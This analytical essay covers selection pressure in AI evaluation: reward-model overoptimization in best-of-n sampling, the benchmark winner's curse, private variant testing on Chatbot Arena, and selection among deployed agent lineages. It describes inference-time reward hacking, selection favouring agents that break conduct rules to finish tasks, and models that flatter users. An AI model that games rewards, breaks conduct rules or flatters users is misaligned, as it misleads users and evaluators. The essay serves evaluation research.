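Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far this can go before it does harm. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As selection by the proxy became stronger, the gold score rose and then fell. The relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, so this kind of decline can occur without any change to the model's weights.

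A recent explanation for problems with checkable answers comes from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Best-of-n succeeds only if the top-scoring correct answer beats the top-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The mean matters most when n is small, and the spread matters most when n is large. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls. The top wrong answers catch up at about

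n* = exp[(μ(correct) − μ(wrong))² / (2(σ(wrong) − σ(correct))²)]

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones. If the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is 0.3 points larger than that of correct answers' scores, n* is about 260. If it is 0.25 points larger, n* is about 3,000. The formula is approximate and ignores how common correct answers are.

Yano and his colleagues studied 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Under most of the reward models they tried, correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. With more sampled answers, the chance of having at least one correct answer kept rising, while the accuracy of the chosen answer often leveled off or fell. They also devised an early-stopping rule that estimates the score distributions of correct and wrong answers from the scores alone. With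 a reward model especially prone to this decline, the rule improved accuracy on the datasets where more sampling lowered it, but not on those where accuracy kept rising.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average goal score either moves in one direction as n increases or turns exactly once. They also study a softer method that picks each answer with a probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is its proxy score and a larger λ means stronger selection. With many candidates, raising λ by a small amount δ gives each answer a relative fitness of about 1 + δ(u − ū), where ū is the current average. The Price equation's selection term for the goal is then

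Cov(w, h) ≈ δ Cov(u, h)

The goal stops rising when the covariance between proxy and goal reaches zero, which is Khalaf and colleagues' condition for the best λ. This covariance weights answers by their current probabilities, not their original ones. A reward model can therefore track the goal well across all answers but poorly among the high-scoring answers that dominate after strong selection.

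One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that was misleading only for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more candidates, the softer method with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more of the goal than always taking the top-scoring answer. Choosing λ this way requires goal scores for a sample of answers, so an independent measure is still needed.

Collecting more human preferences improves the proxy, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable goal gain grows roughly as

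√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons between answers in the reward model's training data, and K measures how far selection moves the outputs from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n, K grows roughly as the logarithm of n. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Under this formula, increasing M from a thousand to a million doubles log M and raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%.

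### Winners on a benchmark

The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark, a set of test tasks that many models attempt. A model's score depends partly on which tasks the benchmark happens to include, so the top score tends to be too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this inflation by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again on each sample. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 percentage points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was highest on a test of only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times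 as many tasks.

The winner's curse is milder here than the formula for independent noise predicts. A model that solves 79% of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the best of 27 equally good models would score about 3.6 points above the average if their errors were independent. But the models all attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every score and gives no model an advantage.

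To check the correction, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The winner's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks, and by 0.73 after the correction. They point out that keeping a benchmark private does not prevent this bias, because it comes from chance rather than from developers tuning their models to the test.

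The curse also affects choices inside a laboratory. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns that it used the same learned evaluator to select and score checkpoints, so its results could favor checkpoints whose errors the evaluator happened to rate highly. Developers can avoid this by choosing on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, apply this idea to prompts that developers tune on a benchmark. They freeze a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly split a fresh set of questions into one part for weighting the prompts and another for scoring them. In their experiments, reporting the winner's original score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

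### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some providers privately tested many variants and published only the result for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants before launching its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for images.

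To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more variants. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 in their fuller description.

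LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also notes that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between them was within the expected noise.

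The objection to the simulation is sound, because the expected gain is proportional to the assumed spread. But overlapping margins do not remove the bias, since a developer who keeps the higher of two equally good results benefits from that noise. The copies' margins of roughly 21 points, if they are 95% intervals, imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then gain about 22 points, which on the usual scale for such ratings means winning about 53% of votes. The operators' figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible for scores based on more votes. The effect is therefore probably much smaller than 100 points, but large enough to change a model's rank when competitors are close.

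New votes reduce the part of the lead that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from voters' real preferences. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is a benefit of the site. This is true if votes are the goal, but many people use the leaderboard as a proxy for general quality. A variant that suits voters' tastes can keep its lead as votes accumulate without being more accurate or more useful elsewhere.

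Training can widen that gap too. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model on different mixtures of data. Increasing the share of data from Arena battles from 0% to 70% raised the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replies that the first test uses only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to real voters. This is also not a case of pure selection among finished models, because the versions were trained on different data.

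A developer who submits many variants to a leaderboard is gaming it if the aim is a higher score, but not if the aim is to find the most useful product. This holds even if no variant changes its answers to win votes. The scores look the same in both cases, as with schools that chose which pupils to test.

Llama 4 also raised a different problem, because the version on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a version customized to optimize for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version separately. People can learn little from one version's score about how another will perform, even if the score is free of noise.

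Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of Singh's coauthors work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and they say they found that Cohere was at a disadvantage. LMArena was defending its own rules. In its first short reply, it stressed that it publishes only the score of the model that a provider releases. Willison objected that this missed the point. Under that rule, readers can't see the other variants' scores or how many attempts the winner needed.

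Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address some of these complaints. The site marks an anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. It also lists retired models publicly. Providers that add a model to the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. But providers can still test several variants and get the results privately. The site has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish every variant's score permanently. The votes cast after release should remove most of the bias from luck, but readers still can't tell how many variants a developer tried.

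### Selection among models in use

After release, users and developers keep choosing among agents. A customer may give the next job to the agent that completed the last one, and a platform may shut down an agent that broke a rule. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this process with a lineage, a population of copies of one agent that share a policy. In each generation, every copy chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. Copies that take the rewarded action each produce m successors, and the others produce none.

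What gets rewarded is the same for all copies in a generation. Let p be the probability that it is the task, and let f be the share of copies that choose the task. The lineage grows by a factor of mf when the task is rewarded and m(1 − f) when conduct is. Its average logarithmic growth is

ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The slope of this expression with respect to f is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = p. If the task is rewarded 80% of the time, the lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies choose the task. A single copy would succeed more often by always choosing the task (80% of the time instead of 68%), but a lineage whose copies all do so dies out the first time conduct is rewarded, which takes five generations on average.

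We can use the Price equation to track the average f, with lineages as the units. If half of all agents belong to a lineage with f = 0.8 and half to one with f = 1, the average is 90%. Rewarding the task makes the second lineage grow faster and raises the average to 91.1%, so the selection term is +1.1 points. Rewarding conduct eliminates the second lineage and lowers the average to 80%, so the selection term is −10 points. The within-unit term is zero in both cases because copies inherit their lineage's policy unchanged. Records from a few generations that rewarded only the task would therefore be misleading about which policy survives in the long run.

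An automated test that rewards only completion produces this kind of selection permanently. It favors the lineage that always chooses the task, whatever the developers intended and even if no agent aims to survive. The result depends on the shared risk, however. If each customer judged its own agent independently, always choosing the task would maximize growth even in the mixed environment. When the outcome is common to all copies half the time, the best share is 88%. Brennan and colleagues support their theory with experiments on small neural networks, not data on commercial models. Real developers also rarely discard every copy after one failure.

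To split a change in the real market into selection and within-unit change, we would need each model's share of use and its value on some trait at two dates. Suppose model A produces 60% of all answers and model B produces 40%, and that 10% of A's answers and 20% of B's flatter the user. A year later, each model produces half of all answers, and an update has raised A's rate to 12% while B's is still 20%. The average rate has risen from 14% to 16%. The selection term is (−0.1 × 10) + (0.1 × 20) = 1 percentage point, and the within-unit term is 0.5 × 2 = 1 percentage point.

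Developers hold most of the data on use, and leaderboard records are a poor substitute because the operators decide how often each model appears. In Singh and colleagues' data, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%.

We would also need to run the same test on every model at both dates, including models that later disappear. Arena requires providers to keep a newly listed model available for only 30 days, so researchers may have to test models soon after release. A single test per model is not enough because an update can change a model's behavior without changing its name.

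Next, we would have to decide which models descend from which. If we count the updated A as a new model, the old A has no successor. B is the only model with an ancestor, and selection contributes 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 3 points. The updated A contributes 0.5 × (12 − 14) = −1 point as a newcomer. The total is still 2 points, but the within-unit change is now zero, even though A's developer made the model more flattering.

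Even with all these records, we would not know why B gained users. They may have liked the flattery, or B may have been cheaper, in which case flattery was a hitchhiking trait. An experiment could separate the two by giving randomly chosen users a less flattering version of B at the same price and comparing how many stay. To tell whether A's developer was gaming, we would need evidence of why it made the update, such as internal test results showing that the developer knew flattery raised A's ratings.
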